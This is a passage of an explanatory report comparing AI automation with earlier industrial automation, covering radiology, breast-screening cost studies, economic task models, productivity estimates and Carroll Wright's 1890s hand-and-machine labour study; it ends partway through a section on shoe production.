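# AI automation, costs and new kinds of work, compared with earlier industrial automation

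## What the claim says and how it can be tested

Automation means having a machine or program do a task that a person did before. It began on a large scale in the textile mills of late eighteenth-century Britain. Since 2022 it has reached writing, programming and office work through language models, AI programs that produce text and code in response to written requests. A common claim about this latest stage is that AI does work more cheaply than people do and, by doing so, widens the range of work that gets done and that people earn money from. Both parts of this claim are vaguer than they sound, as the case of radiology shows.

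### Radiology since 2016

Radiologists are the doctors who interpret X-rays, CT scans and other medical images. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". The fuller quotation in Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* shows that he thought it obvious that software would outdo them within five years, or perhaps ten. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, recalls that nobody on stage pushed back. Gans usefully separates Hinton's forecast about what software could do with an image from his advice, which was about how many radiologists hospitals would want.

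The software did arrive. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared 1,357 medical devices that use AI, 1,059 of them for radiology, according to AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*. Researchers had tested only three of the 1,357 for their effect on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions, so clearance is weak evidence that a tool helps patients. The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, uses more than 250 AI models, as Lohr (2025) reported in *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon*. One measures kidney volume, a task that Theodora Potretzke, a radiologist there, used to do largely by hand with an on-screen ruler. The tool saves her 15 to 30 minutes each time.

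Yet Mayo's radiology staff has grown by 55 per cent since Hinton's talk, to more than 400 radiologists. The number practising in the United States rose from 34,328 in 2010 to 38,306 in 2022, only just ahead of population growth, according to a Yale study summarised in AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions*. Hospitals ignored the advice about training and offered a third more residency posts in 2025 than in 2010, but they still cannot find enough radiologists. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* that radiologists' average pay was $571,000 in 2025 and that their caseload grew 25 per cent between 2018 and early 2025. Hall (2026) notes in *Rising Imaging Volume in Radiology* that the time patients' doctors wait for a radiology report more than doubled over ten years, with most of the increase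 in 2022 and 2023. Hinton told Lohr that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

This falls short of proving that AI creates demand for the people it was supposed to replace. Americans were getting older and more of them had insurance, so the number of scans would have grown anyway. The American College of Radiology's ACR Bulletin reports that imaging per Medicare patient rose 13 per cent between 2005 and 2021, mostly before these tools spread. Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, pays for a study only if a licensed physician does the final read. Malpractice insurers write contracts that exclude diagnoses made by software alone, as Mousa explains in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. In April 2026 the head of New York's public hospitals said that AI could replace "a great deal of radiologists" if the rules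 allowed it, according to Semafor's *Hospitals consider replacing some radiologists with AI* (2026). The head count may therefore partly reflect regulation that keeps people in work that software could already do. Beger, a contributor to *Three Futures for the Diagnostic Radiologist* (2026), expects higher output per radiologist to eventually mean fewer radiologists per department, each with a harder caseload, though rules and payment systems change slowly, so the shift may not be complete by 2035.

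Radiology's switch from film to digital images in the early 2000s is better evidence about demand. Mousa reports that at Vancouver General Hospital, radiologists' productivity rose 27 per cent for plain X-rays and 98 per cent for CT within a year, and nobody lost a job. Across the United States, imaging per 1,000 insured patients rose 60 per cent from 2000 to 2008. Scanners also got faster in those years, so digitisation does not explain the whole increase, but doctors clearly ordered more scans once the results came back sooner.

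### Tasks and jobs

A task is one activity within a job or a production process, such as reading a scan or sewing a sole. A job is the set of tasks an employer pays one person to do. Hinton based his advice about the job of radiologist on a forecast about one task, reading scans.

Mousa cites researchers who followed staff radiologists at three hospitals in 2012 and found that interpreting images took 36 per cent of their time. Supervising examinations, talking to the treating doctors, teaching and reviewing orders filled much of the rest. If software took over all the interpretation and the number of scans stayed the same, those hospitals would still need nearly two-thirds of the radiologists' hours, which would be a severe cut but would not abolish the profession. Radiologists who work from home and read images all day surely spend a higher share of their time on interpretation, so they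 would lose more of their work.

Much depends on whether an employer can separate the task from the rest of the job. The economists Garicano, Li and Wu model a two-task job in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (2026), starting from the observation that labour markets price jobs rather than tasks. Where the bundle of tasks is weak, the employer gives one task to AI and the job narrows. Workers then lose out if demand for the product does not rise much when its price falls. Where the bundle is strong, the tasks only make sense together, and AI makes the worker better at the whole job without replacing them. Radiology looks like a strong bundle, partly because of the law on who signs the report, which a legislature could change.

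Many forecasts skip this step. They rank occupations by exposure, the share of a job's tasks that AI could in principle do or speed up. A job's score is the same whether its bundle of tasks is weak or strong. In his lecture slides *LAIbor Economics*, the labour economist David Autor (2026) still lists as an open question whether thinking in tasks is enough or whether economists need a richer notion of jobs.

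The distinction also helps clarify automation and augmentation, which people often treat as opposites. Automation replaces a person at a task, while augmentation uses a tool to increase what a person can do as they perform the task. The kidney program automated the measuring, and Potretzke still draws the conclusions. Mayo's programs that flag suspicious images for a radiologist to look at first are examples of augmentation.

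### What "lower cost" can mean

"Lower cost" may refer to the cost of one task, the unit cost of the finished product, or the price that buyers pay. Unit cost here means everything spent to produce one acceptable unit of output, including machines, checking and correction. Breast screening is unusual in having published figures for all of these, and the figures diverge widely.

In Sweden two radiologists read every screening mammogram. *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness* (Lyth, Gialias and colleagues, 2025) models a different arrangement, in which AI scores every examination and a second radiologist reads only the 30 per cent with the highest scores. A radiologist costs €79 an hour and reads 29 women's images in that time, so one human reading costs about €2.70. An AI reading costs about €1.90, which is 30 per cent less. But the hospital pays for the AI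 on every examination and saves a human reading on only 70 per cent of them. That saves an average of €1.89 per examination, about the same as the AI costs. For 1,000 women screened from age 40 to 74, the model estimates that the programme would save €20,703 on human reading and spend €20,840 on AI.

The total in the model still falls, by €59,320 per 1,000 women, because AI finds cancers earlier and early treatment is cheaper. This saving is somewhat doubtful because, in the model, AI roughly halves the number of cancers that surface between screening rounds. The model's detection rates came from early results of a Swedish randomised trial with more than 105,000 women. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) gives the trial's final results, in which the reduction was only 12 per cent and could be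 due to chance. The trial did establish that radiologists did 44 per cent less screen reading, with no more false alarms and a higher share of cancers found at screening. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* repeats the 44 per cent figure from the interim report.

British figures show a starker gap between the saving on a task and the saving on the whole product. *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection* (Hill and Roadevin, 2026) puts one human reading at £25.11, allowing for temporary staff, actual workload and the settling of disagreements. An AI reading costs 76 per cent less, at £5.91, of which the licence is only £2.02 and the rest is computing infrastructure, governance and oversight. Yet replacing one of the two human readers with AI lowers the lifetime cost per woman, including treatment,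 by 0.41 per cent. Removing both human readers lowers it by 2.08 per cent, and adding AI to two human readers raises it by 0.95 per cent. These changes are small because imaging, biopsies and cancer care cost the same whoever reads the image.

Extra checking can also cancel out the time AI saves. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* estimates that if AI led radiologists to call back 5.5 per cent of women for further tests instead of 3.2 per cent, the extra work would take more time than replacing one reader saves. Trials so far have found either no rise in recalls or a modest one, so this is more a warning that the saving could easily be lost than a forecast.

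In Washington state the imaging company Rayus offers women an AI reading of their mammogram for an extra $40, according to Radiology Business' *Rayus Radiology joins others in offering $40 mammography AI add-on service*. The software is Transpara, which the Swedish hospital licenses for about €1.90 an examination. The two prices are not strictly comparable, since the American fee has to cover more than a licence. Still, patients there who choose the AI reading pay more, and the technology has not lowered the price for anyone else. RadNet, a competitor, cut its price from $60 to $40 and estimated that about 40 per cent of women take the offer.

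Language models raise the same problem. Their makers price them by the token, a unit of text roughly as long as a short word. Agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task in many steps, using tools, without a person directing each step, can use a very large number of tokens on one task. Token prices are easy to look up and easy to mistake for the cost of the work. Suppose each attempt at a report takes $2 of tokens and $10 of a person's time for checking. If half the attempts are good enough to use (a success rate of 50 per cent) and the rest are discarded, each usable report costs $24. If token prices fell by 90 per cent, it would still cost $20.40. A higher success rate or less checking could lower the cost far more.

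### What "a wider range of work" can mean

The second half of the claim has at least four readings, and evidence for one of them is often poor evidence for another.

New tasks can appear inside an existing production process. When RadNet's subsidiary DeepHealth studied its AI screening programme, an expert radiologist gave a third opinion wherever the first reader and the AI disagreed. AuntMinnie's *Study shows women will pay for AI breast cancer screening exam* calls this a "safeguard review". The task did not exist before there was an AI to disagree with. Because it is paid human work, it supports the part of the claim about new work, but it also adds to the unit cost, which counts against the part about costs.

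People can also start doing things outside their old job. AI changes the cost of performing a task, coordinating it with others and passing on the background the next person needs, so jobs can be split up and recombined even where AI doesn't fully automate anything. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) reviews the theory behind this and notes that there is little direct evidence from real projects. A designer who now writes the code for a website does a wider range of work, but if the client would otherwise have hired a programmer, the total amount of paid work has not grown.

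A third possibility is output that nobody would have paid for at the old cost. Mousa writes that until the early 2000s only exceptional trauma cases got a whole-body CT scan, but doctors began to order them routinely once results came back faster. The $40 mammogram reading is also output of this kind, but a program does the reading. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) point out in *Automation and New Tasks* that machines have the advantage in some new tasks, and they give automated detection as an example. More output, even entirely new output, does not necessarily mean more work for people.

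Finally, new occupations can appear, as machinist and railway conductor did in the nineteenth century. Economists often track this in the United States through "new work", meaning job titles that appear for the first time in the Census Bureau's list of occupations. This measure can miss existing occupations that move into new settings, such as the data analysts and software engineers who are now part of a 40-person AI team in Mayo's radiology department.

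### Effects on labour, and the earlier waves

Most economists use Acemoglu and Restrepo's terms to describe how automation changes demand for labour. The displacement effect is the fall in demand when machines take over tasks. The productivity effect is the rise in demand when lower costs lead to more output, and the reinstatement effect is the rise when new tasks appear that people do. Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that technology doesn't necessarily raise demand for labour by raising productivity. A machine that is barely cheaper than the worker it displaces leaves little saving to spend on anything else. Swedish mammogram reading, taken by itself, is almost a pure case of displacement, because the model removes a third of the human readings and reading costs as much as before. Sweden is short of breast radiologists, so they can use the freed hours for other work, which would not be true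 in every trade.

AI can be compared with three earlier waves of automation: mechanised manufacturing from the late eighteenth century, automatic telephone exchanges from about 1920, and industrial robots, which spread through factories from the 1980s. These earlier waves also give a sense of how long the effects take, which matters because a judgement on language models in 2026 rests on only four years of evidence. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, recounts the economic historian Nicholas Crafts's finding that steam power did not noticeably raise productivity until after 1830, because the industries using it were at first a small part of the economy. Real wages in Britain stagnated while output per worker rose, and the two grew at the same pace only after the middle of the nineteenth century. During the stagnation, Manchester's hand-loom weavers worked 18-hour days for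 collapsing pay.

The imaging programs in the radiology case also differ from language models and agents. Most look for a single finding in a single type of image, so a decade of experience with them is a better guide to how hospitals adapt to narrow tools than to how employers will adapt to general ones.

### Kinds of evidence

No single kind of evidence tests the whole claim, because costs and new work show up in different data. Economic theory can establish the conditions under which cheaper machine work raises demand for labour, but not whether those conditions hold. A US government survey from the 1890s compared hand and machine production of the same articles. It shows how time and cost changed for each task, though only for goods that people already made by hand. Records of cloth, steel and cars over two centuries show whether employment rose or fell as prices dropped, but everything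 else in the economy was changing too. Comparing towns and firms that automated at different dates gives better evidence of cause, for one technology in one period. Job titles and advertisements reveal new occupations but miss new tasks under old names. Prices and graded output show what a task costs when AI does it and how often the result is usable, but they don't measure employment. Experiments isolate the effect of AI on a person's speed and quality, including outside that person's training, but only on tasks that the researchers picked. Usage records, company accounts and surveys of firms come from real work, but companies decide what to publish. National statistics cover everybody, but they mix the effects of AI with those of interest rates, trade and demography. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* judges the evidence on present effects inconclusive. Brookings' *New data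 show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* reports that the share of American workers in highly exposed jobs has barely moved since ChatGPT's release in 2022. That would be true whether AI had changed nothing or had rearranged the tasks inside jobs that people kept.

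## Theory: when cheaper machine work raises or lowers demand for labour

The displacement, productivity and reinstatement effects all come from one model, in which firms choose between a person and a machine for each task. The model explains why a very good machine can be better for workers than a mediocre one.

### The task model

Making a shirt involves many tasks, such as design, spinning, weaving, dyeing, accounting and sales. Acemoglu and Restrepo order all such tasks along a line by how good people are at them compared with machines, with people's advantage growing from left to right. Machines can do every task to the left of a point labelled I, and only people can do the rest. Firms use whichever is cheaper for each task. The model assumes that machines are cheaper wherever they can do the work, so in practice machines do all the tasks to the left of I and people do the rest.

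The line runs from N − 1 to N, so its length is always one. Automation moves I to the right. When new tasks appear that people do better than machines, N moves to the right and the oldest tasks drop off the left end. In the simplest version of the model, the labour share (the part of income that goes to workers) equals N − I. If N is 1 and I is 0.4, workers get 60 per cent of income. If automation moves I to 0.5, they get 50 per cent. If new tasks then move N to 1.1, their share returns to 60 per cent.

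Total pay is income multiplied by the labour share. Automation always lowers the share, so workers as a group earn more only if income grows enough to offset this. That growth comes from the saving on the automated tasks, which can be tiny. Suppose a product costs $100 to make, $60 of it in wages and $40 in machines. A new machine takes over tasks that cost $10 in wages, so the firm now pays $50 in wages per unit and must sell 20 per cent more units to pay as much in wages as before. If the machine does the work for $9, the product costs $99, and a 1 per cent price cut hardly ever raises sales by 20 per cent. If the machine does it for $1, the product costs $91, and sales might grow that much if buyers are very sensitive to price. Buyers who don't want more of the product can spend the $9 they save on other things, which other people help to make.

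Acemoglu and Restrepo use the term "so-so technologies" for machines that are only slightly cheaper than the workers they replace. Their examples include automated customer service, which replaced staff without working very well, and they suspect that some uses of AI are so-so technologies too. The saving also depends on the wage, so the same machine can raise demand for labour where workers are scarce and expensive and lower it where they are plentiful and cheap. Acemoglu and Restrepo suggest this may be why automation seems to have harmed workers less in Germany, Japan and South Korea, where the workforce is ageing fast, than in the United States.

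A better machine displaces no workers if machines already do the task. When a good translation program replaces a poor one, for example, the cost falls and output can grow, but no translator loses work, because the old program was already doing it. Acemoglu and Restrepo find that such improvements nearly always raise demand for labour. Cheaper AI can therefore hurt workers while it is taking over a task and help them afterwards.

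Workers can also gain from automation in an industry they leave. Between about 1850 and 1870, horse-drawn reapers and harvesters helped cut the labour share in American farming from 33 to 17 per cent, when farming was about a third of the economy. Total demand for labour still rose, because the economy shifted towards industry, which paid a larger share of its income to workers. The labour share in industry also rose, from 47 per cent in 1850 to 55 per cent in 1890, which Acemoglu and Restrepo take as a sign of new factory and clerical tasks.

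They also use the model to account for American pay since the Second World War. They estimate that from 1947 to 1987 displacement lowered demand for labour by 0.48 per cent a year and reinstatement raised it by 0.47 per cent, so the two almost cancelled out. Total pay per head of population grew by 2.5 per cent a year, about as fast as productivity. From 1987 to 2017 displacement lowered demand by 0.7 per cent a year and reinstatement raised it by 0.35 per cent. Productivity also grew more slowly, and pay per head rose by only 1.33 per cent a year.

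Acemoglu and Restrepo based these estimates on industries whose labour share rose or fell by more than wages and machine prices could explain, not on a count of new tasks. They assumed competitive markets. If firms gained pricing power after 1987 and kept more of their income as profit, that would also have lowered the labour share, and they would have counted the fall as automation.

### How buyers respond to a lower price

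In the $100 example, what happens to the workers depends on how much more people buy when the price falls. Bessen (2019) builds a model on this point in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*. A worker makes A yards of cloth an hour and earns an hourly wage of w. In a competitive market, the price of a yard settles at its wage cost, so p = w/A. If buyers want D(p) yards at that price, the industry needs L = D(p)/A hours of work. A higher A reduces the hours needed per yard, but it also makes cloth cheaper, so people buy more.

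Whether cheaper machine work raises or lowers demand for labour depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one per cent. Suppose a worker earns $20 an hour and makes 10 yards of cloth an hour, so cloth costs $2 a yard. If output per hour doubles and the wage stays the same, the price halves to $1. At an elasticity of 1.5, buyers want 2.83 times as much cloth, and since each yard takes half the time, total hours rise by 41 per cent. At an elasticity of 0.5, they want only 1.41 times as much, and hours fall by 29 per cent. Hours stay the same when the elasticity is 1.

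The formula assumes that wages are the only cost and that the buyer gets the whole saving. Neither assumption holds for AI, because it costs money to run and some sellers charge extra for it, as the American breast-screening chains do. The last column below shows what happens if half the saving pays for the tool or goes to the seller as profit, so that the price falls from $2 to $1.50.

| Price elasticity | Extra cloth sold when the price halves | Change in hours when the price halves | Change in hours when the price falls by a quarter |
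| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 41% | −29% | −42% |
| 1 | 100% | 0 | −33% |
| 1.5 | 183% | +41% | −23% |

If only half the saving is passed on, the elasticity would have to be about 2.4 for hours worked to stay the same. The usual rule that jobs grow when the elasticity is above 1 therefore overestimates AI's benefit to jobs in markets where competition is weak or the tool is expensive. However, Bessen points out that technology can also attract buyers without a price cut by improving quality or speed of delivery. Digital imaging did this for radiology.

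Elasticity also changes as a product gets cheaper. Bessen borrows an idea from the French engineer Jules Dupuit, who wrote in 1844 that people would put stone to new uses, such as paving roads, if it cost less. Similarly, people will pay a lot for their first set of clothes and much less for curtains. If the possible uses of cloth are spread evenly in value between $0 and $10 a yard, only a fifth of them are worth the price at $8. If productivity doubles and the price drops to $4, three-fifths are worth it, so sales triple and hours of work rise by half. If productivity doubles again and the price drops to $2, sales grow by only a third, because most uses were already worth it at $4, and hours fall by a third. Bessen proves that several common distributions of value give the same pattern. He uses it to explain why employment in cloth, steel and cars rose for decades and then fell.

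By this reasoning, AI should create the most work in services that most people can't afford today, such as private tutoring, and the least in services like payroll processing, which firms already buy in the amount they need. But Bessen's A measures how much a person produces with the help of machines, and he argues that automation usually leaves people doing part of the work. If AI makes the whole product alone, producing it takes no human labour, however much people buy.

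### How large the economy-wide gain can be

Economists often estimate AI's effect on the whole economy with Hulten's theorem, which Charles Hulten published in 1978. Under the theorem, when some tasks get cheaper, the economy's productivity rises by roughly their share of total costs multiplied by the percentage saving on them. If AI takes on tasks that make up 20 per cent of all costs and does them for 25 per cent less, the gain is 5 per cent, or about half a percentage point a year over ten years. Even if AI did those tasks for nothing, the saving would be 20 per cent of costs, and better AI could exceed that only by taking on more tasks.

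In 2024 Acemoglu used this formula to estimate how much AI would add to total factor productivity, which is output relative to the labour and capital used to produce it. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) reports his upper bound as 0.71 per cent over ten years, or 0.55 per cent after allowing for tasks that are harder for AI to learn. The estimates are small because he expected firms to find only a limited share of tasks profitable to automate. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), he also worried that the evidence on savings came mostly from easy tasks.

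In November 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models, estimated that the AI available then could add 1.8 percentage points a year to growth in American labour productivity. *The AI Productivity Gap* (Adhikari, 2026) puts this kind of estimate at roughly 16 times Acemoglu's and attributes the difference to one input, how much faster people work with AI. Both sides think AI affects work that accounts for 18 to 20 per cent of all wages. Acemoglu used experiments in which people worked 1.2 to 1.6 times as fast with AI, while Anthropic's records of real use imply that they work 9 to 12 times as fast.

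That can be only part of the explanation. Working 1.2 to 1.6 times as fast saves 17 to 38 per cent of the time, and working 9 to 12 times as fast saves about 90 per cent, so by a simple count of hours Anthropic's figure is two to five times as large. Acemoglu's doubt that firms will automate most of the work AI can do must account for much of the remaining gap. Anthropic's speed figures are also weaker evidence, because Claude estimated how long each task would take a person with and without AI, and people bring Claude the tasks they expect it to do well.

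Adhikari's comparison is one example of a wider dispute over which inputs to use in Acemoglu's formula. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) uses newer experimental results, assumes that models will keep improving, and gets a gain of about 20 per cent over a decade. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* makes the same point about a 2024 forecast by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, which used the formula and got a very different result. Acemoglu's own figure is now mainly of historical interest. A later revision of *The Tragedy of Productivity* records that in October 2026 he acknowledged that agents had arrived sooner than he expected, though he still thought firms were slow to use them in production.

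Even with perfect inputs, the formula values only the tasks that people already pay for. It leaves out products that nobody could make before, which are half of the claim about AI. Acemoglu made a related point to Fortune (2026). He thinks workers gain most when technology lets them offer something new, and he gave podcasts as an example because they greatly increased the demand for news.

### Tasks that AI cannot do

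Hulten's formula works best for small changes. For large ones, it matters whether the automated tasks can substitute for the others. If software instantly did all the image interpretation that took up 36 per cent of radiologists' time in the 2012 study, each radiologist could handle at most 56 per cent more cases, because the remaining tasks would take as long as before and become bottlenecks.

Anthropic later revised its estimate with this in mind. The calculation uses an elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily a worker can replace one task with more of another. At an elasticity of 1, the estimate remains at the original 1.8 percentage points a year. At 0.5, where tasks depend on each other, the gain falls to between 0.7 and 0.9 points. For example, a teacher who plans lessons faster with AI still spends just as long in the classroom. At 1.5, where workers can concentrate on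 whatever AI speeds up most, the gain is 2.2 to 2.6 points. Allowing for Claude's failures lowers the original estimate to between 1.0 and 1.2 points, or to between 0.6 and 0.8 when combined with an elasticity of 0.5. Anthropic assumed these elasticities rather than measuring them, and the highest result is about four times the lowest.

Bottlenecks slow growth but can raise pay. When AI makes half of a job nearly free, customers want more of the finished product, and the human half becomes scarce. Anthropic cites an argument by Gans and Avi Goldfarb that partial automation can raise workers' income for this reason, until AI does the whole job. Pay could then rise for years before it collapses, so rising pay in a job exposed to AI would not be good evidence that the job is safe.

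Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect checking to be the main bottleneck. In their model, the cost of having AI do something keeps falling, while the cost of verifying it depends on human attention, which doesn't get cheaper. The $24 report in the earlier example fits this model, since most of its cost is a person's time. They note that the first popular uses of language models were chat, images and short pieces of code, all of which a person can check in seconds. They also see a problem with the supply of checkers, because people learn to judge work by doing the routine version of it as juniors, and AI is taking over that work. AI could check AI, but they warn that the two may share blind spots. That seems right for a legal memo but too pessimistic for work that can be tested automatically, such as a program that either runs correctly or does not.

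Economists also disagree about how fast AI will make the economy grow, mainly because they differ on how quickly it will remove successive bottlenecks. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept that AI's abilities are exploding but consider growth above 10 per cent a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest a baseline of 4 to 5 per cent, still far more than Acemoglu's figure implies. Anton Korinek, an economist who now leads research at Anthropic, warns that fully automating AI research could set off a growth explosion within three years (Cole, 2026, *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously*). *Bridging Distant Ideas* cites a 2026 model in which explosive growth is possible despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

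### Easy tasks and expert tasks

Besides changing how much labour employers want, automation can change who is able to do a job, and this affects pay separately. Autor and Thompson, in *Beyond Job Displacement*, compare accounting clerks and inventory clerks, two American office jobs that computers changed over the past 40 years. Both did routine work that software could take over. Accounting clerks' wages rose by 39 per cent and their numbers fell by 32 per cent. Inventory clerks' wages fell by 13 per cent and their numbers rose by 175 per cent.

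Autor and Thompson argue that software's effect on pay and employment depends on which tasks it removes. Accounting software did the filing and arithmetic and left the difficult reconciliations to the clerks. Fewer people could do the remaining work, so those who could earned more. Scanners and stock systems did the inventory clerk's hardest work, such as tracking goods and calculating prices, and left counting and shelving. Almost anyone could do that, so more people entered the job and pay fell. The same task can be easy in one job and expert in another. Proofreading is an easy part of a professor's job but an expert part of an editorial assistant's, so a proofreading program helps the professor and threatens the assistant.

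Two occupations prove little, and online shopping surely increased demand for warehouse workers. Autor and Thompson's broader evidence covers 303 occupations from 1980 to 2018. They scored each task's expertise by how specialised the vocabulary in its description was. When a job's expertise score rose by one standard deviation, wages rose by 18 per cent and employment tended to fall. Gaining or losing tasks, regardless of difficulty, moved pay and employment in the same direction. Both effects operate at once, so employment in a job that loses its expert tasks can still fall if AI removes enough of them.

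Anthropic applied the idea to its own records by estimating how many years of schooling each task requires. The tasks people bring to Claude need an average of 14.4 years, against 13.2 for all tasks in the economy, so removing them would leave work that needs less schooling on average. By Autor and Thompson's reasoning, there would be more travel agents and technical writers, at lower pay. There would be fewer real estate managers, at higher pay, because they would lose paperwork and keep the negotiations. Anthropic acknowledges that schooling is a poor measure of expertise. An electrician connecting a circuit breaker, for example, needs considerable skill but little formal education. Growth in the number of travel agents also seems unlikely when customers can ask the AI to plan their trips.

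### Whether new work for people could run out

In the task model, automation need not permanently reduce workers' share of income, because new tasks keep appearing. But Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that people are better than machines at those tasks, and the model cannot show that this will remain true.

The economist Daniel Susskind challenges this assumption in his 2020 book *A World Without Work*. He describes a process of "task encroachment", in which machines take on more and more tasks over time, including some that once seemed to need human judgement. He accepts that growth will create demand for new things, but argues that nothing guarantees people will be the best choice to make them. Korinek and Donghyun Suh model the same worry in their 2024 paper *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that can do every task people can do. They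 rank tasks by complexity and assume that automation reaches the simpler ones first. If there is no limit to how complex human work can get, and enough of it is very complex, wages may rise for ever. If there is a limit, wages collapse when automation reaches it. They can also fall earlier, if automation frees workers faster than the economy builds up the capital to employ them.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, starts from an equally radical assumption but reaches a less grim result. He supposes that computers can do any kind of work with a finite amount of computing, and that the supply of computing grows without limit. He separates bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, from supplementary work, such as hospitality or the arts, which the economy can grow without. Computers end up doing every kind of bottleneck work, possibly alongside people, while some supplementary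 work may stay entirely human.

People still earn wages in this economy because computing is scarce and their work saves some of it. The value of the computing they save also caps their pay. If the computing needed to replace an hour of someone's work could otherwise produce $30 of output, no employer will pay more than $30 for that hour. The cap also applies to supplementary work, since an employer would automate it if it cost more. Output keeps growing with the supply of computing while wages level off, so the labour share falls towards zero.

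Restrepo also argues that workers as a group earn at least as much as they did before AI. They could always cut themselves off from the AI economy and produce things the old way, so in a competitive market they would do no worse by staying. Particular workers can still lose a great deal. If computing power limits automation, AI takes over tasks gradually and pay adjusts smoothly. If missing capabilities limit it, a breakthrough can remove the last task that made a skill scarce, and pay for that skill drops at once.

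Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, respond that gains to workers are "much less assured". Restrepo compares full automation with no AI at all, which does not rule out that workers could do worse than they do today. He concedes that workers who cut themselves off from the AI economy would have to compete with it for land, energy and rare minerals, although he thinks AI would also help to expand the supply. Owners of AI might also gain enough political power to stop markets from paying workers what they contribute.

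Other replies are more hopeful for workers. Thompson and colleagues note that fans watch athletes because they are people, so a machine that performed better would not be a substitute. They also think computing costs could leave many tasks with people for a long time, and cite a computer vision study which found that people would remain cheaper for some tasks for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. Restrepo's own numbers also suggest that his end state is a long way off, unless programs can do most work with far less computing than a brain uses. He puts the world's computing capacity, from a 2023 estimate, at 10^21 operations per second and a human brain at 10^16 to 10^18. Even at the low figure, eight billion brains have about 80,000 times the capacity of those computers.

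Autor and Thompson call the idea that new work will run out the "lump of expertise fallacy", after the old mistake of thinking there is a fixed amount of work to go round. Web designers and data scientists, for example, needed knowledge that hardly existed before their jobs did. But this history may not be a reliable guide to AI. Autor and Thompson point out that earlier machines could only follow instructions that someone had written out, while modern AI learns from examples, much as people do. Workers in the past could move to tasks that nobody knew how to write instructions for, but AI may be able to do those tasks too. Autor and Thompson also admit that new expertise usually benefits different people from those whose expertise lost its value, and that it may not appear quickly enough to offset the losses.

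### What theory leaves to measurement

Most of these arguments depend on a few numbers that cannot be derived from theory, including how much AI lowers unit cost, how much of that saving reaches buyers, and how strongly buyers respond. The last two must be measured for each product, because an elasticity from the cloth trade is a poor guide to demand for legal advice. For the whole economy, the size of the gain depends on the share of costs in tasks that firms actually automate, which may be much smaller than the share in tasks AI could do. It also depends on how much the remaining tasks limit total output.

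Predicting the effect on a particular occupation requires knowing whether AI removes the easy part of the job or the expert part, which an exposure score alone does not show. The rate at which new tasks for people appear is the hardest to estimate. Acemoglu and Restrepo could infer it only from labour shares over decades, and nobody can measure in advance whether people will be better than AI at work that does not exist yet.

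## A matched comparison: hand and machine production in the 1890s

In 1894 the US Congress asked the Commissioner of Labor, Carroll D. Wright, to investigate how machines affected workers and the cost of production. Strikes and a slump had made the subject urgent, and the economist David A. Wells blamed much of the unrest on labour-saving inventions. Wright had already published some striking examples. In 1886 he reported that a worker with hand tools finished one musket stock in a ten-hour day, while three workers with machines finished at least 125. Selected examples like this may not be typical, so for the new investigation his staff spent five years timing the production of hundreds of ordinary goods, one task at a time, by hand and by machine. Wright published the results in 1899 as *Hand and Machine Labor*, in two volumes totalling almost 1,600 pages.

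Wright's tables contain data on individual tasks. Even today, economists who use the task model rarely have such data and usually have to infer the tasks from job descriptions.

### How the investigators made the comparison

For each product, Wright's agents collected records from two producers who used hand methods and two who used machines, and he printed the more complete record of each kind. The products were very specific, such as a triangular saw file four inches long. For every task, the agents noted the time it took, the tools and power source used, and the workers' job titles and pay. They then matched each hand task with the machine task that did the same work.

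The labels "hand" and "machine" are loose, because hand producers used saws, chisels and other simple tools, and factory workers still did many tasks with the same tools. Wright thought an essential feature of machine production was that each worker made only a small part of the article.

His agents were told to find the most advanced factories and the most old-fashioned hand producers, who were already disappearing. For about a quarter of the products, they found hand producers still at work nearby. For the rest, they relied on old records and on people who had once made the product by hand, in one case as far back as 1813. On average, the hand records are 27 years older than the machine records. The agents also tried to avoid goods whose factory version was worse, and they seem to have succeeded, since they judged the hand-made version better for only a small share of the goods.

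Wright wrote in 1900 that a summary of his data would be of the greatest value but that the calculations were impossible. In the early 1970s the economic historians Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman still thought the tables too complex to digitise. Three other economic historians, Jeremy Atack, Robert Margo and Paul Rhode, eventually digitised them and describe the process in *Digitizing Carroll D. Wright's "Hand and Machine Labor" Study* (2023). Wright's report covers 672 products, of which 626 are manufactured goods. Atack, Margo and Rhode analysed 610 of these in *"Automation" of Manufacturing in the Late Nineteenth Century* (2019), leaving out foreign producers, producers who used horses and pairs with missing data.

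### A pair of men's shoes

One of the products is a medium-grade men's lace-up shoe. A shoemaker made a single pair to order by hand, and a factory made 1,500 pairs by machine. To compare them, Wright's staff scaled both times to 100 pairs.

The shoemaker's work consisted of 72 tasks and the factory's of 173. The shoemaker chose the leather in one step, probably so that the uppers of a pair came from the same hide. The factory cut the parts from many hides, so it needed eight operations to sort and match them. The factory also combined some tasks. A shoemaker used one awl to lock the shank in place and another to attach the outsole, while a heavy sewing machine did both at once.

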